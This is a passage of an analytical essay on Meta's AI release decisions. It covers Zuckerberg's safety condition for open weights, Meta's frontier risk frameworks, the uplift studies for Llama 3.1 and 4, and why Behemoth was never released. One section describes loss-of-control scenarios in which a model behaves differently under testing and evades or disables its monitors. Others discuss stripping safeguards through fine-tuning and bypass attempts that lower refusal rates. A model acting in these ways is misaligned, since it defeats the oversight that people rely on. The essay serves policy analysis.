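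Meta also dropped the laboratory scenario that resembled Patel's smallpox example. A broader scenario about complex chemical or biological work remains and may cover the same case.

A new section covers loss of control, when people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. In one scenario, a model recognises when people are testing it and behaves differently in real use. In others, it evades or disables the systems that monitor it. Meta now had a rule for the danger Patel raised in 2024, when he asked about a lying model.

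Version 2 also has some numbers, which the 2025 text lacked. For hacking, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. In one of these, the model tries to break into a realistic company network without setting off its alarms.

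For biology, Meta gave an example of the standard that a higher-risk model's safeguards must reach. On a test called BioTIER, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while answering up to 60 per cent of those testers' requests unsafely. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater. These thresholds at least don't change when a rival releases a model, but the biology one is low for an ability that Meta itself classes as potentially catastrophic.

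### Open weights under the 2026 rules

Meta applies the same thresholds to open-weight and closed models but assumes different attackers. For a closed model, it considers people who can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering. For an open-weight model, or one offered with a fine-tuning service, it also considers people who can train the model further. Meta therefore promises to train such a model in the dangerous field before release, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. If Meta first offers a model as a closed product and later publishes the weights, it must update its safety report.

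This is the closest Meta has come to adopting the mitigation reading. Its rules now include the fine-tuning objection that Zuckerberg conceded to Patel. Read strictly, they allow Meta to publish the weights of a high-risk model only if its safeguards survive retraining, and Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguards can. In practice, that should limit Meta to publishing models that are no more than moderately dangerous even without their safeguards.

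Whether the rules work this way depends on how Meta tests the safeguards. The BioTIER percentages apply to a model as Meta trained it, and a good score is little evidence of how a copy will behave once somebody has retrained it to comply with requests it would have refused. Meta set no comparable figure for safeguards after retraining.

Meta also promised to study whether a dangerous hacking ability helps defenders more than attackers. It would consider giving a model with such an ability first to defenders, such as large software providers and widely used open-source projects. The framework still reflects Zuckerberg's concern for defenders, but it allows Meta to give them access that it withholds from everyone else.

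By October 2026 Meta was using another name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that Meta evaluated the model under this framework and that it met the thresholds for release. It also reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own.

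Meta did not explain in the announcement how this framework relates to the one from April. It may be the same document under a new title, since Meta had renamed it before, or a third version, since Meta had promised to update it at least once a year. The April thresholds may therefore no longer have applied. Meta gave detailed results in the model's documentation but said the full evaluation report would follow soon, so outsiders received the weights before they could read Meta's full case for releasing them.

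### The board's role

Zuckerberg's wording in 2024, "we feel", left the decision to Meta's leaders, and the 2025 framework gave it to an unnamed "leadership team". Version 2 of the framework names two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who rate each model and decide whether Meta may deploy it. Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, but the reports go to the same two executives as well as to an internal governance team. The board of directors had only a general duty to oversee the company's products and its compliance with regulations.

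Zuckerberg promised Meta's independent board more power in August 2026, around the time he published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about who should control AI. In it, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, the board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* adds that the board would do this, "not Zuckerberg himself".

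"Independent" presumably refers to the directors who do not work for Meta, because Zuckerberg chairs the board. If they use the power, they could be a real check, for instance by refusing to accept a standard under which a model fails 60 per cent of the time under attack, or by insisting on a test of safeguards after retraining.

But approving the criteria is different from approving each release. Neither report makes clear whether the directors must review a model before Meta publishes it. If they found a mistake only afterwards, it would be too late to stop an open-weight model. Zuckerberg also controls the votes that elect the directors, so he could replace any who opposed him, though people would almost certainly notice.

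Meta does not appear to have published anything about how the arrangement has worked, such as which directors are involved or whether they have rejected any criteria. It did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open two months later, so it is unclear whether the directors had approved the thresholds the model met.

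## Did Llama 3.1 or Llama 4 come close to meeting the condition?

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It reported no test result suggesting that any of them had the kind of ability Zuckerberg seemed to have in mind. For the 405B model, Meta supported this with two experiments involving human participants. For Llama 4, it gave a one-sentence conclusion about hacking and no result for chemical or biological weapons.

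### Hacking with and without the 405B model

The 405B model was still in training when Zuckerberg first spoke to Patel. Meta released it on 23 July 2024 with a research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gave more detail on the security tests. Both papers describe an uplift study in which 62 Meta employees volunteered to play attackers. Half were experts in breaking into computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

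Each volunteer first spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with access to the internet but not to a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. A typical attack had four phases: mapping the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining fuller control of the machine. The researchers counted how many phases people completed and how long each took.

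With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases. Neither group's results changed by a statistically significant amount. No novice finished all the phases of either challenge.

The novices' result is consistent with the model having given anything from no help to a good deal. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that people's success varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. As a rough guide, a study that compares 31 people with their own earlier scores has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change about half the size of the usual spread in individual changes, and would often miss a smaller one.

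Another problem is that everyone worked without the model first. Volunteers may have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, which would make the model seem more helpful than it was. They may also have been short of time before their next meeting, or have waited politely for the model to finish a long answer because researchers were watching, which would hide some of the model's benefit. Meta could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model by having half the volunteers use the model first.

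Meta also tested whether the models could carry out attacks by themselves. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. In a simulation of one, the 70B and 405B models wrote and ran their own commands against a machine with known flaws. They found its open network services, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed, in 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B. The 405B model did better on exercises with very small programs, beating GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading closed models, by 23 per cent. Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress.

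They also said that in the ransomware test they had not prompted the models to reason step by step, fine-tuned them for hacking or given them more elaborate tools. Google researchers had already found that tools and multi-step prompting made language models much better at finding software flaws. The test therefore shows how the models performed with little help, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of them.

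### Planning a chemical or biological attack

The second uplift study was closer to Patel's worry about smallpox. Meta put people in teams of two and gave them six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each plan had to cover how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver the agent, including how to get restricted materials and avoid detection.

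Some teams had only internet resources. The others also had Llama 3 models that could run code and search both the web and hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had preloaded. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either the 70B or the 405B model, or for either chemical or biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely. Meta's safety post from the same day, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), said more cautiously that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift".

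The design had several strengths. Meta gave the model useful tools, had outside experts help, and ran a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed. It also compared the model with the internet alone, which was a more demanding test than the comparison with rival chatbots that the 2025 framework later allowed.

But the paper does not give the number of teams, the size of the difference between the groups or the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether the result rules out a modest uplift or only a large one. The separate results for each model and type of weapon are even weaker evidence, since each comes from only some of the teams.

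A written plan is also an imperfect measure of danger. A team can write a convincing plan and then fail in the laboratory, so the study might have exaggerated the risk if it had found an uplift. The study could also have missed a model's most valuable help, such as working out why a culture has died in the third week of a project, because it covered only six hours of planning.

### Did Meta test the model without its safeguards?

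Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) criticized Meta for running "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system", because Meta seemed to have tested only the version it had trained to be safe. The center pointed out that researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards for about $200. It saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once someone removed its safeguards.

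The criticism is partly wrong. Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of the model to test phishing, which means tricking people into giving away secrets or opening harmful files, so that safety training would not hide the model's abilities. Meta therefore had such a version and understood why it was needed. Human graders gave the 405B model an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90.

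The objection still applies to the biological study, though, because Meta did not say which version the teams used. If the model sometimes refused to help, that could have lowered the teams' scores, and the result would partly reflect a safeguard that can be removed. Some people would not even have to remove it, because Meta also published the base model, which had never had this fine-tuning, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*.

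Later work suggests that the distinction matters more for larger models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones answered more quiz questions about hazardous biology correctly, and could still do so after researchers removed their safeguards. A model that answers such questions well might still be little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

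A model can also become more useful after its release as people find better ways to train it. By early 2025, researchers could teach an ordinary language model to reason at length by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked examples. This cheap method was not available when Meta tested the 405B model, but anyone with the weights could now try it. A developer judging how dangerous an open model might become has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

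None of this shows that the 405B model was dangerous. Meta tested it in several ways and found weak or ordinary abilities, except for one strong result on toy programs. The tests suggest that the model offered no dramatic help, but they can't rule out a smaller amount of help or show what a determined group could have done with a modified copy.

### What Zuckerberg wrote on the day of release

Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the model. He divided the harms of AI into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harms ranged from bad health advice to a system that pursues a goal at humanity's expense. He argued that open models should be safer against these harms because many people can examine them.

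For deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg proposed first asking whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with information quickly found through Google. Both of Meta's uplift studies followed this test, using the web as the baseline. He had not framed the question this way to Patel three months earlier.

He then considered a future in which individual bad actors might use AI to create entirely new harms from public information. That sounds very much like a qualitative change. He responded with the balance of power he had described to Patel, adding that governments and large institutions, which have more computing power, could use widely available AI to hold small bad actors in check.

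Zuckerberg neither repeated nor withdrew the safety condition in the letter. He wrote that Meta tests its models for meaningful harm and aims to reduce the risks before release, and he did not say what Meta would do if it could not reduce them. But someone who read only the letter would probably conclude that Meta's answer to more dangerous AI was to spread it more widely. Zuckerberg also called open-source AI a long-term platform, whereas in April he had stressed that he was not committed to releasing everything.

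In discussing China, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from rival states, because spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. If he was right, Meta would gain less safety by withholding a model. But a government that stole the weights would have reasons to keep them to itself, while a public release would also give them to criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen them.

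Zuckerberg was more consistent about business. He wrote in his letter that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue. The commercial condition rested on this assumption, which he treated as a lasting difference between Meta and its closed rivals.

### How close was the 405B model to the frontier?

Meta called the 405B model the first open-source model at the frontier, which was roughly fair. Training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Mowshowitz judged similar to the number used for earlier frontier models. In Meta's own comparison on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the model scored 51.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, scored 59.4.

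So the model was close behind the best closed ones, and people could already use systems of about the same ability that their developers controlled. By publishing the weights, Meta gave up that control over its own model, but it did not introduce new abilities.

### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

Meta released its next two large models on 5 April 2025. Scout and Maverick take images as well as text, and both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small share of their weights for each fragment of a word. Maverick is nearly as large as the 405B model on disk but uses about one twenty-fourth as many weights at a time. In its model card for the two, Meta (2025) compared them with the older model:

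| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 109 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Hardest GPQA questions | 49.0% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 27.7% | 32.8% | 43.4% |

Maverick was clearly better than the 405B model at science and programming, though its main training took about a seventeenth as many calculations. The estimate for Maverick is about 2.2 × 10²⁴, using the standard rule of thumb of multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of word fragments processed in training, then by six. This estimate leaves out the computation used for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to teach Maverick. A regulator or company that looked only at the size of a training run would have rated Maverick as less of a concern than the 405B model.

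The best closed models had improved faster. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement, compared Maverick favourably with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model. Neither was the strongest closed model available. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and reported that it scored 84 per cent on the same GPQA questions.

Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score came from an "experimental chat version". The independent survey *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) classed the claim as marketing that should be read separately from the results in the model card. By the end of April, the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 35th on the site.

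Maverick therefore trailed the best closed models by more than the 405B model had. Part of the gap came from reasoning models, which use extra computing time to work through a problem before they answer and which Meta had not yet released.

### What Meta disclosed about the risks of Llama 4

Llama 4 was Meta's first major release after it published the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, but its model card gives less detail on risk than the Llama 3 paper. For chemical and biological weapons, the card describes "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether the models could help people plan or carry out attacks, but gives neither results nor a conclusion.

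The section on hacking is a little better. Meta worked out which abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and ran the challenges on Llama 4 and comparable models. It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The card gives no scores for the challenges and does not assign either model one of the framework's three risk levels.

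The launch announcement mentions filtering the training data, which Zuckerberg had suggested to Patel as a way to keep out knowledge about bioweapons, but it does not specify what Meta filtered out for that purpose. It also describes an automated tester that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over a long conversation. Neither document reports a test in which anyone retrained the models to remove their safeguards.

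Meta may well have had good evidence that Scout and Maverick were safe to publish, given how far they were behind the leading models. But outsiders could check less of Meta's reasoning than they could for the 405B model, even though Llama 4 was more capable and Meta now had a written framework to apply.

### Shut out of Europe for legal reasons

Meta did restrict the Llama 4 release in one new way. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so this covered every Llama 4 model Meta had released. Europeans could still use products that other companies built on these models.

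According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta blamed the restriction on "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act. Since that reason was legal, the restriction isn't evidence about the safety condition. It could hardly have worked as a safety measure anyway, because Europeans who ignored the terms could get a copy elsewhere. It does show that Meta was willing to limit an open release when its own interests seemed to require it.

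### Zuckerberg's second interview with Patel

In late April 2025, Zuckerberg returned to Patel's podcast for an episode called *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. They discussed open source for about 14 minutes, but Patel did not ask what would make Meta withhold a dangerous model, and Zuckerberg did not repeat the safety condition.

Patel began with the licence, which was stricter than the one used by DeepSeek, a Chinese company with strong open models. Developers had to display the words "Built with Llama", and the name of any model they trained using Llama had to begin with "Llama". Zuckerberg said he did not consider the terms onerous. He said that if there were many other good open models and the licence became a reason to avoid Llama, "then we'll have to reevaluate the strategy". In context, he seems to have meant loosening the licence rather than giving a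 new reason to close models.

Patel then asked whether Meta might stop building Llama and use other people's open models. Zuckerberg replied that Meta needed models of particular sizes and speeds for its own apps, though he was happy for a team to use Anthropic's Claude if it suited a task better. He also worried that other companies were opening models only because Meta did, which was an argument for Meta to keep publishing even when good alternatives existed. As a warning, he gave the example of Google's Android phone software, which had started out open and become steadily more closed.

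When Zuckerberg discussed safety, he mostly talked about other countries' models. He said a model with ties to a foreign government might write code with hidden weaknesses that the government's spies could exploit. He thought developers training their own models on a foreign model's output could reduce the danger by sticking to tasks with checkable answers and filtering the code. He described whether open AI could be safe and trustworthy as a question from Llama's early days that Meta had done much of the work to answer.

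His view of AI progress had also shifted. In 2024 he had told Patel that a runaway increase in machine intelligence was not particularly likely. Patel now asked him about the theory that automating software engineering and AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and Zuckerberg called it "pretty compelling". He still thought that building data centres and power supplies would slow progress, but he expected AI to write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months. Neither man raised the question of when to stop publishing models, which had become more pressing if Zuckerberg now found rapid progress more plausible.

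He gave a similar account of Meta's motives the same week in *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery. "The decision to open source is downstream from the decision to build it," he said. Meta built models because its own services needed them, and decided to open them afterwards. He also said that Meta had discussed sharing training costs with other companies but had not reached a deal, and that he was assuming Meta would pay for everything.

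The commercial condition is easier to understand because Meta built Llama mainly for Instagram, WhatsApp and its other products. It could stop publishing the weights and still get most of what it had paid for. In April 2025 Zuckerberg saw no reason to stop. He planned to sell access to Llama at roughly what it cost Meta, and he thought the company earned more by using its processors to improve recommendations and advertising.

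### Why these releases reveal little about the condition

Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth, which was still in training, would be Meta's "first model that's sort of at the frontier". That is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim for the 405B model nine months earlier. By that account, Meta had not yet had to decide whether to openly release a model as capable as anyone else's.

A model that trails its rivals is less likely to show a qualitative change. Its developer can also see what has happened since people began using stronger closed models, so it is less likely to be surprised. Such a model can still be dangerous. It might be unusually good at biology but mediocre at everything else, or it might give attackers an ability previously available only behind a rival's filters.

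Maverick's release is weak evidence about whether Meta would withhold a dangerous model. If Maverick is harmless, Meta would publish it whether the company was sincere about withholding dangerous models or willing to publish anything that helped its business. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely, and who put the chance that Maverick was dangerous at 2 per cent, should lower their confidence in Meta's sincerity from 50 per cent to about 49.5 after the release. With a 10 per cent chance of danger, it would fall to about 47.

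The testing is slightly better evidence than the release that Meta took the condition seriously. A company that didn't care about the condition might not have paid specialists to grade hypothetical weapons plans, although it might have done so to reassure governments. Meta's response to a bad result would show whether it cared, but it reported no such result for Llama 3.1 or Llama 4. It also hadn't announced, before the Llama 3.1 studies, how much uplift would stop the release.

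## Why was Behemoth never released?

Behemoth was the largest Llama 4 model and the only one that Zuckerberg said was at the frontier. Meta announced it on 5 April 2025 alongside Scout and Maverick, but never published its weights. Almost everything known about why comes from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously. They complained about the model's performance, and no source says Meta withheld it because of a dangerous ability.

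### The model Meta previewed

*The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's launch announcement, lists Behemoth at nearly two trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so Behemoth needed about seventeen times as much computation for each fragment of a word. At two bytes per parameter, a copy would take up roughly 4,000 gigabytes, five times as much as the 405B model.

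Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 processors and said Llama 4's training data exceeded 30 trillion word fragments. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion of them, the usual rule of thumb gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about a third more than Meta's earlier 405B model took, and about half the 10²⁶ that Meta later included in its definition of frontier AI.

Behemoth's main purpose was to teach the smaller models by distillation. In ordinary training, a model is given "she poured the hot" and learns only that the next word in this text was "tea". In distillation, a teacher model might give "tea" a 50 per cent chance, "coffee" 40 and "water" 8, and the student learns to match these probabilities. Meta trained Maverick on both the real next words and Behemoth's estimates, adjusting the balance as training went on. It did most of this while Behemoth was itself in training, which spread out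 the computation needed to run such a big teacher.

Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. The company claimed the best results only among "non-reasoning models", which excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zuckerberg went further, and R&D World quoted him as saying that Behemoth was "already the highest-performing base model in the world". A base model is one that has not yet been fine-tuned.

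Fine-tuning Behemoth had been difficult. Meta threw out 95 per cent of the example answers it had prepared, compared with about half for the smaller models, so that it could concentrate on the most useful ones. It also rebuilt its system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Meta presented these changes as successes. Its only stated reason for not releasing Behemoth was that the model "is still training".

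In late April Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth was "coming up". He worried about whether anyone could use it. Meta had needed new infrastructure just to fine-tune the model, and he wondered what an average developer would do with something so large. He said developers could distil it into smaller models, which he thought could keep 90 or 95 per cent of a big model's intelligence at a tenth of the size. He did not question whether releasing it would be responsible.

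### The delays reported in May

On 15 May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was postponing Behemoth. The story also circulated as Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Meta's internal target for the release was originally April, in time for its first conference for AI developers. It moved the internal target to June, then to "fall or later". Meta had never promised the public a date.

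Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly, and that some staff doubted whether it was enough of an advance on earlier models to justify a release. Engineers and researchers also feared that it would not live up to Meta's public statements about it. Senior executives blamed the team that built Llama 4 and were considering changes to its management. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

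Other articles soon repeated the news, including Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) and Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Both relied on the Journal, so they don't independently confirm its report.

Long delays were common at the time, so a delay is poor evidence that a developer has found something alarming in its model. The Journal noted that OpenAI had expected to have GPT-5 by about mid-2024 and still had not released it, and that Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had announced the year before.

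### What may have gone wrong in training

The Journal's sources mentioned "training challenges" without describing them. A more detailed account came in July from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, described Behemoth as a failed training run and set out what they believed were the main causes. (Dylan Patel is not the podcaster who interviewed Zuckerberg.)

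One suspected cause was Behemoth's version of attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier text. In its simplest form, attention takes four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. To reduce this, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks. The first fragment in a block could not draw on anything before it, except in some layers of the model that covered the whole text. A reasoning model's working can run to pages, so these breaks could make it lose track of its reasoning. The analysts thought Meta had lacked the tests to notice this in time.

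They also blamed a change in how Behemoth divided its work. The model has 16 "experts", which are groups of weights that handle different fragments. Most models of this type choose the experts for each fragment. According to the analysts, Meta began by having each expert choose its fragments instead, which keeps all the processors equally busy. This method works in training, when an expert may have more than 100,000 fragments to choose from, but it works badly when the model is writing an answer one fragment at a time. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training, and the analysts believed the model ended up worse than if Meta had used that method from the start.

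During training, Meta also switched from public text collections to text from its own web crawler, and had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates. Finally, the analysts thought Meta had made some design choices in the full-sized model without testing them properly on smaller ones, because the team had competing research plans and nobody to choose between them.

This diagnosis comes from outside Meta, which has not confirmed it. It would explain how the model could do well on some tests in April and still disappoint the people trying to turn it into a good reasoning model. It would also explain why more fine-tuning did not solve the problem, since faults in a model's design and early training are hard to fix later.

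### Talk of a closed model

By July, Meta had a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. On 14 July, Eli Tan reported in the New York Times that the previous week Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* quotes the key passage, which Tan attributed to two people with knowledge of the matter.

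Tan's sources added that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed it because of poor results in internal tests. Testing stopped when the new lab started work, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reposted as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing*. Nobody had made a final decision, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve one.

A Meta spokesperson, whom neither article names, replied, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said Meta would keep releasing leading open models, but had not released everything in the past and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". Zuckerberg had similarly told Patel in 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything, but he also gave a safety reason for holding a model back. The spokesperson gave no reason, and neither confirmed nor denied that Meta might drop Behemoth.

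Siegler, a technology writer, said it was nonsense to claim that the position had not changed. He also suspected that people who wanted Meta to stay open had leaked the discussions to put pressure on its leaders. If so, they had a motive to stress the threat to openness, but their account of the model's test results could still be accurate.

On 19 August the New York Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Notebookcheck attributed the decision to "disappointing tests". Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* added that the team was considering making the new model closed. So the team had reportedly given up on Behemoth before it decided how to release its replacement.

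Meta appears never to have announced the cancellation. In August 2026 its *Llama 4* product page offered Scout and Maverick for download but did not mention Behemoth. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta returned to open weights that month, but with a new model, Muse Glimmer.

### Was Behemoth too dangerous?

None of the reports about Behemoth mentions a worrying result in biology, hacking or any other dangerous field. On 30 July 2025, two weeks after the New York Times wrote about Behemoth, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. But Zuckerberg was discussing the risks of superintelligence, while people inside Meta were complaining that Behemoth was hardly better than its predecessors.

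Meta's reported behaviour does not fit the danger explanation well either. Under its Frontier AI Framework, signs of a dangerous ability should have led to further tests and a search for mitigations. Instead, Meta reportedly stopped testing Behemoth when the new lab took over. It also continued to offer Maverick, which had learned from Behemoth. If Behemoth had alarmed Meta, the company would have had reason to check what Maverick had picked up from it. However, Maverick learned from Behemoth during the early stage of training and would not have inherited abilities that Behemoth gained later.

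Meta had a motive to mention danger if it had found any. "Too powerful to release" is a more flattering explanation than "not good enough", especially for a company whose engineers feared that the model would fall short of its advertising. But Meta had also spent two years defending open models, and admitting that one was too dangerous would have helped its critics. Meta's silence is therefore only modest evidence that it found no danger.

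The safety condition would have allowed Meta to offer Behemoth as a closed product, but Meta did not do so. Cost alone could explain that choice. Zuckerberg had already told Patel that nobody would want to run something so large in a consumer product.

### Poor performance and the change of strategy

Poor performance is the best-supported explanation. The Journal's sources gave it in May, and the New York Times' sources gave it in July, after a reorganisation. However, the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, and some of those people may have wanted to shift blame.

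Evidence from named sources is thinner and concerns Llama 4 as a whole. According to AI Productivity, Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results had been "fudged a little bit" and that different versions of the model were used for different tests. He added that Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Axios' *Scoop* (April 2026) described Meta's new models as an attempt to catch up after Llama 4 "fell significantly behind".

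The poor reviews inside Meta don't necessarily contradict its benchmark claims, because a model can beat three chosen rivals on several tests and still be a disappointing assistant. Rivals were also improving, so a model that looked strong in April might look ordinary by autumn. Behemoth was also costlier to run than Maverick, and a small improvement would be hard to justify at seventeen times the computation per token.

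A change of strategy cannot explain the first delays. Meta missed its April target and reportedly abandoned a June one before Wang arrived, when Zuckerberg was still promising an open release. The new lab's preference for a closed model could have contributed to the final decision in the summer. But if Meta's leaders had objected only to releasing Behemoth openly, they could have kept it as a closed model. They reportedly started again instead, which suggests they did not think it was worth keeping.

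The two explanations are connected. Behemoth's troubles helped persuade Zuckerberg to bring in new leaders, who had little reason to spend months fixing a model they had not built. Most likely, Behemoth underperformed, Meta kept postponing it, and the new team dropped it after taking over. When Meta returned to open weights in 2026, it had no strong reason to publish a model that was more than a year old.

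### Why withholding a model is not enough

Zuckerberg had never promised to release every safe model openly. Meta could therefore have withheld Behemoth because it was dangerous or because it was mediocre, and outsiders might not have been able to tell which, since Meta would have published nothing in either case.

Showing that Behemoth met the condition would require evidence that the model had a dangerous new ability and that Meta's leaders decided to withhold it for that reason. Useful evidence would include a risk rating under the framework, test results, or a statement from a named executive. Meta gave a safety reason when it delayed the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023, but it published nothing comparable for Behemoth.

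The same gap makes it impossible to show that Behemoth was safe. Meta's model card for Llama 4 covers only Scout and Maverick, and outside researchers could not test Behemoth because they never had access to it. Even if the performance problems were real, Behemoth could have been a mediocre assistant but unusually capable in one dangerous field. No evidence suggests that it was, but Meta has not published the tests that would rule it out.

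## What reasons did Meta give for turning to closed models?

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first new language model after Llama 4, without publishing the weights. It gave no reason at the launch, but Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, later cited safety, saying that tests during training had found high risks, particularly in biology. Meta's leaders had reportedly been considering a closed model since July 2025, before they could have had those results.

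### The new lab

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as part of a sweeping reorganisation after the failure of Llama 4. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). He and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rival companies with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

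Zuckerberg described the division to investors on 30 July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). It combined Meta's existing teams for foundation models, AI products and long-term research with a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang led the division, Nat Friedman ran products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao was chief scientist.

Zuckerberg also said Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2. Neither seems to have come out before Muse Spark, which was Meta's first model in a year according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

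### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

On the morning of the investor call, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's website. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have their own superintelligent assistant, and contrasted this with a future in which a central system does all the valuable work and people live on handouts.

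Zuckerberg devoted only a few sentences to openness. He wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but expected it to "raise novel safety concerns". He said Meta would therefore have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that a free society still required Meta to empower people as much as it could.

In 2024 Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. In the letter, he gave superintelligence as the reason for caution but did not make clear whether Meta would start being careful when superintelligence arrived or while it was still approaching. He named no dangerous ability in the letter and had not volunteered one in 2024, though he did discuss bioweapons then when Patel pressed him. Both times, he left the decision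 to Meta.

The bigger difference is in what Meta would then do. The podcast remark, "Then we won't," is a refusal to release at least the model in question. The letter only promises care, and Meta could still release any model after thinking it through. The letter is therefore a weaker commitment than the podcast remark, though many readers took it as a sign that Meta was becoming more restrictive.

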